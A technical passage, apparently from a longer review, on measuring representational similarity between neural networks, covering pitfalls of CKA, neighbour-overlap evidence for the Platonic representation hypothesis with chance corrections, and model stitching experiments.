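In another experiment, they changed a trained network instead of its recorded activations. They continued training it to keep its outputs the same while pushing the CKA between its layers towards chosen values. Accuracy was 85.9% before this training, 85.5% after they made all the layers similar to one another, and 85.4% after they made them all dissimilar. They could also make the heatmap of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree with almost no loss of accuracy. In a network whose layers they had made similar, they found that training had moved a group of images from one class far away from everything else. This is the method in their theorem, although the training goals did not specify it.

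Davari and colleagues accepted that many of these shifts may never occur in ordinary use, and they did not conclude that researchers should abandon CKA. They urged particular caution with models whose training procedure is unknown, such as those downloaded from the internet.

At least one version of the problem arises in ordinary training. In large image-recognition networks, dozens of consecutive layers can have a CKA close to 1 with one another, which appears as a bright block on a heatmap. Yet the same layers have low similarity across networks trained from different seeds. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) explained both observations in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*. In these layers, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance, so CKA reduces to the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. That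 component mostly separates a small group of images from the rest. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but a different seed.

Removing the 10% of images with the largest values on the first component eliminated the block in all three training runs examined, and in one run removing 1% was enough. The high CKA within each network and the low CKA between networks therefore both came from a minority of the images, and neither result showed how the networks represented the rest. Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks without the block by penalising a dominant first component. These networks generalised equally well, so the directions with the most variance were evidently not essential to the task.

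### Very large activations in language models

Language models have an extreme form of the same imbalance. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) documents a few exceptionally large activations in every model family it covers, including LLaMA, Mistral, Phi-2 and Falcon. They occur in a small number of channels (coordinates of the residual stream) and only at certain tokens. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one feed-forward block, whose output contains massive activations when one particular channel in its input passes a threshold. The position of that channel is fixed for each model.

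The effect of massive activations on variance differs between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in models of this kind one or two principal components can explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B and OLMo, the largest activations were only 30 to 40, and explaining the same share of variance required hundreds of components. The 2024 survey, however, found massive activations in Llama-3-8B. These activations occur only at certain tokens, so the two results may differ because the studies included different tokens. CKA scores could differ for the same reason.

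In the five models that *LastOPD* (2026) examines, the average size of the largest channel is 32 to 83 times that of the median channel. As a rough illustration, suppose one channel in a model with 4,096 channels has 50 times the standard deviation of each of the others, and so 2,500 times their variance and 6.25 million times their weight in CKA. Two models that shared that channel and nothing else would score above 0.999. Centring the columns removes any part of a large activation that is the same on every input, but an activation that appears at some tokens and not at others remains. If two models produce their massive activations at the same tokens, a high CKA may reflect only that overlap.

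One way to check whether a few dimensions dominate CKA is to recompute it without them. *LastOPD*, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, computes linear CKA between the two models' layers, then repeats the calculation without the largest 1% of channels in each. Rescaling every channel to the same variance also reduces the influence of the largest ones. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) recommended this kind of standardisation after finding that as few as one to three dimensions dominated cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in models such as BERT and GPT-2. Both methods lose CKA's invariance to rotation, because a rotated copy of the same layer would have different channels to drop or rescale. Removing the leading principal components preserves that invariance.

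### The case for weighting by variance

The directions with the most variance may also be the ones that matter most. Kornblith and colleagues defended giving them more weight because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its input varies most. They also found some support in their own networks. In the last pooling layer of a CIFAR-10 network, which has 64 units, networks trained from two seeds shared a subspace of about ten dimensions, and the dataset has ten classes. The agreement went beyond separating the classes, since in another of their networks the average CKA computed on one class at a time was similar to the CKA on all the images.

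For language models, the evidence is mixed. Timkey and van Schijndel found a "striking mismatch" between the dimensions that dominated similarity and those that mattered to the model's behaviour. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined last-layer dimensions that are extreme on most inputs, and found that many different models use them to favour frequent words. These results are compatible because a dimension can have a real but narrow function. Two models that agree on such a dimension have both learned which words are common, but sharing this feature is little evidence that they share the thousands of others.

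Benchmarks with known answers offer a more direct test. *ReSi* runs six tests on 24 similarity measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two of the tests compare similarity scores with differences in the models' accuracy or predictions. Three use groups of models trained in different ways and check whether a measure rates models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. The last checks whether neighbouring layers score higher than distant ones.

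No measure was best for every type of network. Linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half. Jaccard similarity, which compares the nearest neighbours of each input, was best for vision models.

One of the benchmark's group tests checks whether a measure can distinguish models that rely on different features. It uses models trained on data with artificial clues to the correct label. The reliability of the clues varied, so some models learned to rely on them and others did not. For a ResNet18 image classifier, CKA separated the groups perfectly, with a score of 1.00. For BERT it scored 0.38, and the best of the 24 measures reached only 0.64. A measure can therefore rank first for language models overall and still fail to show that two of them depend on different features.

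The ranking also covers only the final hidden layer of models trained for classification, so it does not show how well CKA works in the middle layers of a language model, where one or two components can hold most of the variance.

### What a high or a low CKA licenses

A CKA of exactly 1 means that one layer's activations on the tested inputs can be rotated and uniformly rescaled to match the other's. A score of 0.99 does not guarantee even an approximate match, since half of each layer's variance in the worked example was unrelated to the other layer. It shows only that the directions with the most variance arrange these inputs in nearly the same way. Even this conclusion requires enough inputs, because standard CKA also rises for unrelated layers when there are many units and few inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*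 (2024) addresses this bias.

*Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses linear CKA to compare language models across seeds, notes that the score "does not by itself identify which specific features are shared." The score can also be high even when networks have learned nothing in common. Davari and colleagues found relatively high CKA between the early layers of a network trained on the true labels of CIFAR-10, one that had memorised random labels and an untrained one, although their filters looked nothing alike. Similarity to untrained networks was much lower in the networks that Kornblith and colleagues compared, so each comparison needs its own untrained control.

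A low CKA shows that at least one layer has strong structure that the other lacks, but the layers may still hold the same information, and a classifier built on one may still work on the other. The difference may come from one channel or from 1% of the inputs. Recomputing the score without the most extreme inputs, and again without the leading components, shows whether it does.

No single threshold separates a good score from a poor one. Cloos and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to recordings from a monkey's brain, while testing whether a classifier could decode information about the animal's task from it. On one dataset, the score at which most of the task information became readable ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. On another, the classifier still did worse than on the real recordings even when CKA was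 close to 1. When they optimised CKA and Procrustes together on that dataset, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

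## Neighbour overlap, chance baselines and the claim that models converge

CKA depends mainly on the directions with the most variance. Neighbour overlap compares only which inputs lie closest together, regardless of the exact distances. It provides the main evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that networks converge on one shared representation as they become more capable. The strength of that evidence depends on the score unrelated networks would get and on how close an input must be to count as a neighbour.

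### Counting shared neighbours

For each input i, let S(i) be the k other inputs whose activation vectors lie closest to its own in the first network, and let S′(i) be the corresponding set in the second. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

overlap = (1/N) Σᵢ |S(i) ∩ S′(i)| / k.

Suppose k = 3 and the nearest neighbours of a beagle photograph are a terrier, a spaniel and a fox in one network, and a spaniel, a wolf and a terrier in the other. The photograph scores 2/3 because the two sets share two of their three members, regardless of order. Researchers usually scale every activation vector to length 1 first, so the nearest inputs are those whose vectors make the smallest angle with the photograph's vector.

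Like CKA, the score does not change with rotation or overall scale. It also does not change under any distortion that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours the same. If the second network's representations of dog photographs were shifted together, far away from those of building photographs, CKA could change a great deal, but the overlap would stay the same as long as dogs and buildings were not among each other's k nearest neighbours before the shift.

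The two networks can take different kinds of input. Given a set of captioned photographs, row i of one matrix can hold a vision model's activations on photograph i, and row i of the other can hold a language model's activations on its caption. The score then measures how often photographs that are neighbours in the vision model have captions that are neighbours in the language model.

### The Platonic hypothesis and its first evidence

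*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, as networks would see reality only through images or text.

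"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks can get closer to the best available representation, so two large networks are more likely to end up at the same one. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, which narrows the options. These arguments make convergence plausible, but they don't predict how similar any two existing networks should be.

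They also derived convergence mathematically for an idealised case. Contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish observations that occur together from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, the dot product between the vectors for observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

the logarithm of how much more often a and b occur together than chance would predict. If each event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence, these statistics are the same for images and for sentences. Both networks then arrive at the same table of dot products, and so at the same geometry.

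Huh and colleagues acknowledged that the derivation fails when an observation loses information, as when a caption omits most of what a photograph shows. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) add in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that vectors of a few thousand numbers could reproduce such a table for billions of items only if the table had a very simple structure (a low rank). They know of no evidence that it does. It is also unclear how far the argument extends to ordinary language models, whose training is not contrastive.

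The first part of the evidence came from comparing 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using k = 10 nearest neighbours. Models that solved more of 19 benchmark tasks shared more neighbours with one another. However, 60 of the 78 were ResNets, each trained on one of many datasets, some of them synthetic, so differences in training data may explain part of the pattern.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. The highest overlap was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. CKA had shown only "a very weak trend" in their early tests. They preferred neighbour overlap partly because the exact distance between unrelated things, such as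 an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

### Wide layers look alike by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić identified two artefacts that can raise the similarity scores of larger models even when the models have nothing in common. One comes from layer width.

Take two layers of D units that contain independent Gaussian noise, recorded on N inputs. CKA is ‖RᵀR′‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ ‖R′ᵀR′‖). Each of the D² entries of RᵀR′ is a sum of N random products and has an average square of N, so the numerator is about ND². In the denominator, RᵀR also has D diagonal entries of about N, each of which contributes N² to the squared norm. The denominator therefore comes to about ND(N + D), and

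CKA ≈ D/(N + D) = (D/N) / (1 + D/N).

With 1,024 inputs, the scores expected for unrelated layers are:

| Units per layer | CKA | Neighbour overlap (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

As with Procrustes, the cause is that random vectors in a wide layer are nearly at right angles. The table of dot products therefore has large values on its diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small values everywhere else, so all such tables look alike. Neighbour overlap leaves out self-comparisons. For random vectors of any width, a neighbour in the first network has a k/(N − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the second, which is 10/1,023 here.

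Real layers are less prone to this than Gaussian noise because their variance lies mostly in fewer directions. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that when N inputs are paired at random, the average CKA is exactly √(dd′)/(N − 1), where d and d′ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² as before. Two layers of 4,096 units with an effective dimension of 50 would score about 0.05 by chance on 1,024 inputs, whereas Gaussian noise of the same width would score 0.80.

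Debiased CKA removes the artefact by leaving out the diagonals of the two tables and adjusting the centring to match. Unrelated layers then score zero on average, and individual scores can be negative. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe tested it in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with random matrices of up to 250,000 units. Standard CKA rose as the second matrix gained units, while the debiased score stayed at zero.

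They then compared image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brain activity. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images lowered standard CKA only slightly for fMRI scans and not at all for MEG, which records the brain's magnetic fields. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings. When the recordings were correctly paired with the images, it showed slight agreement for fMRI and none for MEG.

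### The best of many layer pairs

The other artefact comes from depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often score every pair of layers and report the highest result. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs, and two models with 80 layers have 6,400. The highest of many chance scores exceeds the average chance score, and the gap tends to widen as the number of pairs grows. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found that the best CKA score was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Since larger models are usually deeper and wider, similarity can appear to increase with size even if their representations are unrelated.

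Their correction works with any similarity measure and handles both artefacts:

1. Score every pair of layers and record the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the second model's inputs so that, for example, the captions no longer match the images. Use the same shuffle for all of its layers.
3. Score every pair of layers again and record the new highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles, 200 times in their simulations. Each model's internal geometry stays intact, but the correspondence between the models is gone.
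5. Sort T together with the 200 shuffled scores and take the 191st smallest of the 201 as the threshold τ. If the models are unrelated, T exceeds τ at most 5% of the time.
6. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T does not exceed τ.

After correction, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and a neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14. A perfect match still scores 1. Correcting each layer pair separately and then choosing the best one does not work, because the choice inflates the score again. The method is also valid only if the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames from each of many videos, the shuffles must preserve the groups.

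### What survives the correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1,024 Wikipedia images with 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language models' capability:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

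A version of CKA that compares only short distances showed no agreement after the correction. They concluded that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one because networks with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but not the other way round.

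Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the correction itself may have removed the CKA trend. The layer pair with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold, and that pair need not have the highest real score. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.35 with a threshold of 0.10. A larger model's best score is 0.40, but one of its other layers has a high effective dimension, which raises the threshold to 0.30. After correction, the small model scores 0.28 and the larger one 0.14, reversing their order.

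Something similar happened in three of the four language model families they tested. The table shows the rank correlation between model size and the best CKA score with vision models:

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

For debiased CKA, whose chance level is zero at every layer, the correction changed these correlations by at most 0.06. With layers chosen in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign in all four families. Whether models converge in their overall geometry is therefore still open. This evidence is limited because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons included only three model sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

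The trend in neighbour overlap depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues truncated the largest activation values before looking for neighbours. With truncation, the trend in neighbour overlap at the middle layers of BLOOMZ was 0.84. Without it, Shi, Han and colleagues measured −0.92, and the CKA trend fell from 0.70 to −1.00. A shuffling test cannot reveal this problem because the shuffled data also contain the very large activations.

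### When the order of distances is shared

CKA and neighbour overlap can disagree even about two networks that order all distances identically. If every distance in one network is an increasing function of the corresponding distance in the other, all the neighbours match, but CKA can still be low. Shi, Han and colleagues prove that two common contrastive objectives produce this situation in an idealised model. A squared distance x in one network becomes

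2(1 − e^(−x/2t))

in the other, where t is a training setting called the temperature. At t = 0.1, squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.99 and 2.00. The order is unchanged, but the second network barely separates the two larger distances.

This explanation of the Aristotelian result does not fit the real models. For 136 pairs of vision and language models, one network's squared distances were predicted from the other's, first with a straight line and then with any increasing curve. The curve typically explained only another 0.04% to 0.12% of the disagreement, so most of what the straight line leaves unexplained is disagreement about which inputs are closer together.

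*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Aristotelian comparison changes two things at once, because CKA is both more global than neighbour overlap and more sensitive to distances. To separate the two, the paper compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. After the same correction, the trees of more capable models still shared more links, which the paper takes as evidence of global convergence. But Shi, Han and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links in such trees come from joining inputs to their nearest neighbours. Comparing the trees therefore mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1.

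You and colleagues also gave less credit for a shared neighbour when its distance differed between the networks, and the trend weakened as they made this rule stricter. In the middle of their three settings, a 1% difference in distance reduces the credit to 37%, and in the strictest it reduces the credit almost to zero. Networks can therefore fail the stricter tests even when their distances are fairly similar.

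### How near is a neighbour?

Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%. In a collection that small, the nearest match for a photograph of a vintage car may be some other vehicle, and two models can agree because the collection contains no better match. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million captioned images. With k fixed at 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. The overlap remained stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection.

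Pairs of models with the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. The original link between overlap and capability also depended on this coarse scale. With a million images, the link disappeared at k = 10 but was present when k was 1% of the collection.

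With k fixed, the test becomes stricter as the collection grows, so a falling score does not contradict the agreement seen at a coarser scale. The important difference is how fast the score falls for different pairs of models. When Shi, Han and colleagues enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 images while keeping k = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap between vision models declined more slowly, and the overlap between Pythia language models that differed only in their seed hardly declined at all. Agreement between two runs of the same model seems to extend to fine distinctions that models of different modalities do not share.

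*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) provides reference points for the original score of 0.16. On the same Wikipedia images, the best vision–language layer pair scored 0.143, compared with 0.538 for two vision models and about 0.5 for two language models. The vision–language score rose above 0.3 on datasets with better captions. About 100 principal components captured most of this overlap, although the language models' layers had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. The score therefore shows little about what the remaining directions represent.

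The evidence that better models agree more is also less clear for newer models. Among the 55 language models that Koepke and colleagues tested on the Wikipedia images, the most capable did not continue the earlier trend on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst and colleagues suspected that the short, noisy captions were the cause. With long captions written by people, the correlation between overlap and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.66, compared with 0.46 on the Wikipedia images. It was still 0.59 after they cut the long captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics benchmark did not correlate significantly with overlap.

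### The choice of inputs and models

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested how far a similarity score depends on the inputs. They computed linear CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Pairs that were more similar than others on one dataset were usually more similar on other datasets too, with an average correlation of 0.756 between datasets. The correlation was weaker when one of the datasets was specialised, such as medical scans or photographs of aircraft.

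The training objective mattered more than architecture or size. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn without human labels, carried over best from one dataset to another, while those between models trained on labelled categories and models trained on image–text pairs carried over worst. On datasets limited to one domain, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. But on ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations, contrary to a simple reading of the Platonic hypothesis.

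Bangachev and colleagues measured neighbour overlap between language models and text-embedding models on groups of 500 English words, from common to rare, and found that overlap fell steadily as the words became rarer. The pattern held when they used only words that every model processes as a single token, and when they looked at nouns, verbs and adjectives separately. So two models that agree on everyday vocabulary may agree much less on the unusual inputs that a safety test is likely to include.

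An untrained control is needed even with a shuffled baseline, because two untrained networks given the same inputs can score well above the shuffled level. Similar inputs tend to produce similar activations even when the weights are random. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 for randomly initialised language models, higher than the 0.612 for trained ones.

### From shared neighbours to shared features

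Bangachev and colleagues propose that networks have the same neighbours because they detect the same attributes. They use the usual model, in which an input's representation is a sum of feature directions, one per attribute, plus noise. Which attributes are present depends only on the input, while their directions and strengths differ between networks. If the directions are nearly at right angles, the dot product of two inputs' representations is approximately the sum, over shared attributes, of the product of the two strengths. An input's neighbours are then mostly the inputs that share the most attributes with it. These neighbours can be the same across networks even when the exact distances differ.

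They tested the idea by training SAEs with 16,384 features on 30 sets of representations from vision, language and multimodal models. Neighbour overlap was usually higher between the SAE features than between the original activations, especially across modalities. Most exceptions were pairs with the same modality. This fits their explanation, although some of the gain may have come from discarding features active on more than 10% of inputs. Subtracting the average activation, which also removes what most inputs have in common, increased the overlap for every pair of models.

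One study matched the SAE features of two models one to one and found that the total correlation was thousands of standard deviations above its level on shuffled data. This shows that the two sets of features are related, but not how many features have a good match, because with enough inputs even a weak correlation is many standard deviations above chance.

Even if their model is right, neighbour overlap is a weak test of whether networks share any single feature. If an input has 32 equally strong attributes, each accounts for about 3% of the squared length of the input's vector, so a network could lack one of them and still have nearly the same neighbours. A feature that is active on one input in a thousand would appear about once among 1,024 inputs, so its absence from one network would hardly affect the average overlap. Choosing inputs that differ mainly in the property of interest makes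 the test more sensitive, but a rotation can still spread that property over different units without changing any neighbours.

Low overlap does not prove that features differ, either. Suppose two language models both represent the topic and the tone of a text, but topic produces larger activations in the first model and tone produces larger ones in the second. The neighbours of a cheerful weather report would be other weather reports in the first model and other cheerful texts in the second. A linear probe could still read both properties from either model.

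## Model stitching: can one network use another's representation?

Model stitching joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another and tests whether the combination still performs a task, whereas CCA, CKA and neighbour overlap compare recorded activations. A small trained map translates the activations at the join. If the combination performs well, the second network can use what the map gives it, but good performance may require much less than shared features.

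### Building and scoring a stitched network

Let f≤ᵢ be the first i layers of one network, the sender, and let g>ⱼ be the layers after layer j of another, the receiver. The stitched network is

h(x) = g>ⱼ(T(f≤ᵢ(x))),

where T is the stitching layer. Researchers freeze both networks, train only T, and measure performance on test data. The stitching penalty is the error of the stitched network minus the receiver's own error. If the receiver misclassifies 5% of test images and the stitched network 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

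The result depends on how expressive T is. With no map, stitching fails even between networks that differ only in the order of their units. A large nonlinear map could solve the task by itself, whatever the sender provides. Most researchers choose an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a fixed offset. In convolutional networks, this is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same matrix at every position in the image. In transformers, the map applies the same matrix to every token. Such a map is simple but can have many parameters, since a matrix between two 512-channel layers has 262,144 entries.

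The training loss matters too. Task loss matching trains T so that the stitched network predicts the correct labels or reproduces the receiver's output probabilities. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) tried both labels and output probabilities as targets and found highly correlated results. Direct matching trains T to reproduce the receiver's own activations at layer j, without regard to the task.

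Stitching results also depend on which network is the sender. If the sender represents shape and colour but the receiver uses only shape, T can discard the colour. If the networks swap roles, T cannot restore the missing colour information. Stitching can therefore succeed in one direction even when one network represents much more than the other.

### The case for interchangeable networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers to find out whether differently trained networks capture the same visual information. Their receiver was AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, which had an error rate of 43%. They replaced its early layers with those of three similar networks. One had also learned from ImageNet, another from Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, and the last from a mixture of the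 two. The stitched networks had these error rates on ImageNet:

| Stitched after | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a trained map, the error exceeded 99%. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic and interchangeable, while the fifth is more specific to the task the network learned.

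In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) argued more broadly that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. They called this the "Anna Karenina" scenario, as opposed to a "snowflakes" scenario in which every network has its own internals. For each of six architectures, they trained two networks on the same kind of images from different seeds and stitched them together at successive layers. Stitching reduced accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points.

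Networks trained in very different ways could also be stitched together. On ImageNet, Bansal and colleagues joined the early layers of self-supervised networks to a network trained on labels, with a penalty of at most about 5 points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, they found a penalty of at most 3 points, although the CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. They attributed the low CKA values to directions that did not matter for classification. For example, appending 1,000 random coordinates to a layer would lower CKA, but a stitching layer could give them zero weight.

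Replacing a network's early layers with those of another network sometimes improved its accuracy. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, and layers from a wider network improved a narrower one. Bansal and colleagues took this as evidence that more data and larger models produce better versions of the same representations.

They also used an untrained sender to check that the stitching layer was not learning the task itself. The penalty was high at later layers but low at early ones. A low penalty at an early layer is weak evidence that two networks learned similar representations, because even random filters preserve enough of the image for the receiver to use.

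### Distant layers fit too

Bansal and colleagues stitched only corresponding layers. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and, for all 256 ordered pairs of networks, stitched every block of the first into every block of the second. They expected each layer to fit one or two layers at a similar depth.

A sender's layer could be stitched with high accuracy to almost every receiver layer that came earlier in relative depth. For example, the output of a block three quarters of the way through one network could replace the input to a block a quarter of the way through another, even though early blocks normally process edges and textures and late blocks mostly represent the object's class. If high accuracy meant similar representations, most of a network's layers would have to be similar to one another.

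Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers might retain more detail about the image than researchers usually assume, or T might be "hacking" the receiver by producing unrealistic activations that it still classifies correctly. To test for hacking, they compared T's output with the receiver's normal activations. The two usually differed more than when they had trained T to match those activations, but the gap was too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

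Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for hacking. They stitched layers of ResNet-18 networks and small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. For each receiver layer, they trained a detector to tell its normal activations from abnormal ones. After task loss matching, the detector could distinguish the output of the stitching map T from normal activations in most cases, often perfectly, even though the stitched networks were usually very accurate.

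They also stitched networks to themselves. When the sender's and receiver's layers were the same, T started as the identity map, which already reproduced the network exactly. Training on the task still moved some layers' activations outside the normal range. High accuracy therefore does not show that the receiver is getting the kind of representation it learned to use.

### Colour, birdsong and random noise

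Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether stitching can distinguish networks that rely on different information. They gave each class of handwritten MNIST digits its own background colour, so that either shape or colour was enough to identify the digit. They then trained ResNet-18 networks to rely on only one of the two, using modified versions of these images.

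The receiver had learned from digits on randomly chosen backgrounds, so it had to classify by shape. It was 97.8% accurate on images with matching colours. Replacing its first layers with those of a network trained only on plain coloured rectangles raised its accuracy to 99.9%. By the usual standard, the two networks were fully compatible, although one classified by shape and the other by colour.

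Some information about shape might still have passed through the colour network. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a receiver trained on greyscale digits and trained T on images containing only the coloured rectangles, with each colour standing for a digit. The stitched network was 100% accurate on such images at every layer they tried.

They also replaced the sender with artificial activations. For each class, they drew one random vector and added a little noise to it to make thousands of examples. A stitching layer trained on these clusters gave full compatibility with a digit classifier. They repeated this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tried several other combinations. The table shows the accuracy of the stitched networks in percent, by the receiver block at which the transplanted activations entered:

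| Sender → receiver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Final classifier | Receiver's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters → ImageNet | 5 | 4 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15 | 19 | 25 | 46 | 76 | 88 | 78 |
| ImageNet → stylised images | 58 | 59 | 62 | 65 | 70 | 74 | 60 |
| Stylised images → ImageNet | 11 | 11 | 18 | 30 | 45 | 49 | 76 |

The birdsong network identified ten species from images of sound. Smith and colleagues paired each species with one of ten ImageNet classes and trained T so that photographs of a class activated the output for its paired species. The stylised images were ImageNet photographs with misleading textures, which force a network to rely on shape, whereas ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture.

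Comparing these scores with the receiver's baseline exaggerates some of the successes, because artificial clusters are much easier to tell apart than photographs. Scoring 100% on them shows that the later layers of an ImageNet classifier can produce the right labels from inputs that contain no visual information, but not that noise is a better representation than one learned from images.

The same experiments undermine the use of stitching to decide which representation is better. The colour-only network's layers raised the digit network's accuracy, so by that standard they were better. But the digit network's layers also raised the colour-only network's accuracy, from 68.6% to 98.5%. The digit network even improved when stitched to itself, from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the stitching layer was evidently contributing to the task.

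### Why separable clusters are enough

Simple linear algebra explains most of these results. Suppose the sender's activations for class c lie close to an average vector m_c. For each class, choose any vector v_c that the receiver's later layers assign to that class. T then needs to satisfy

T m_c = v_c for every class c.

Put the K vectors m_c side by side as the columns of a matrix M, and the vectors v_c as the columns of V. If no column of M is a linear combination of the others, a solution is

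T = V(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ,

because multiplying it by M gives V. The columns can be independent in this way whenever there are no more classes than units in the sender's layer, and random vectors almost always are. Ten classes fit easily into a layer of 512 units. Even the 1,000 classes of ImageNet fit into the 2,048 units that feed a ResNet-50's final classifier.

This solution works regardless of why the sender groups its inputs as it does. The clusters may reflect digit shapes, colours or random numbers, and T only has to move each one to where the receiver gives the desired answer. Smith and colleagues showed this by stitching networks back to themselves with the labels shifted by one, so that the stitched network had to label an image of a 0 as "1". This worked well at later layers, even though a network that can tell 0 from 1 must represent them differently. In the equation, shifting the labels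 only reorders the columns of V.

The clusters must also be tight enough that T does not move their outer members across a class boundary. When Smith and colleagues doubled the spread of the random clusters from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy in a digit classifier fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. In convolutional layers, T must apply the same matrix at every image position, so it has to meet more conditions than the equation above sets. This may be one reason the random clusters failed in the first blocks of the ImageNet network, though Smith and colleagues suspected that longer training might have helped.

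The mechanism also explains Hernandez and colleagues' results. Late layers separate the classes well, so T can map their clusters to suitable places in an earlier layer of the receiver. Early layers do not yet separate the classes, and if their output enters the receiver at a late layer, too few layers remain to separate them.

### Matching activations directly

Balogh and Jelasity proposed direct matching as a remedy. They fit T by linear regression to bring its output as close as possible to the receiver's normal activations on the same inputs, then run the rest of the receiver to measure accuracy. The remaining distance between the two sets of activations can also serve as a score. Because the fit doesn't use the labels, T cannot send a cluster to an arbitrary place just because the receiver produces the right answer there.

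They tested the methods by asking how often the highest score identified the correct layer, first within the same network and then in a network trained from another seed:

| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Other seed, ResNet-18 | Other seed, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
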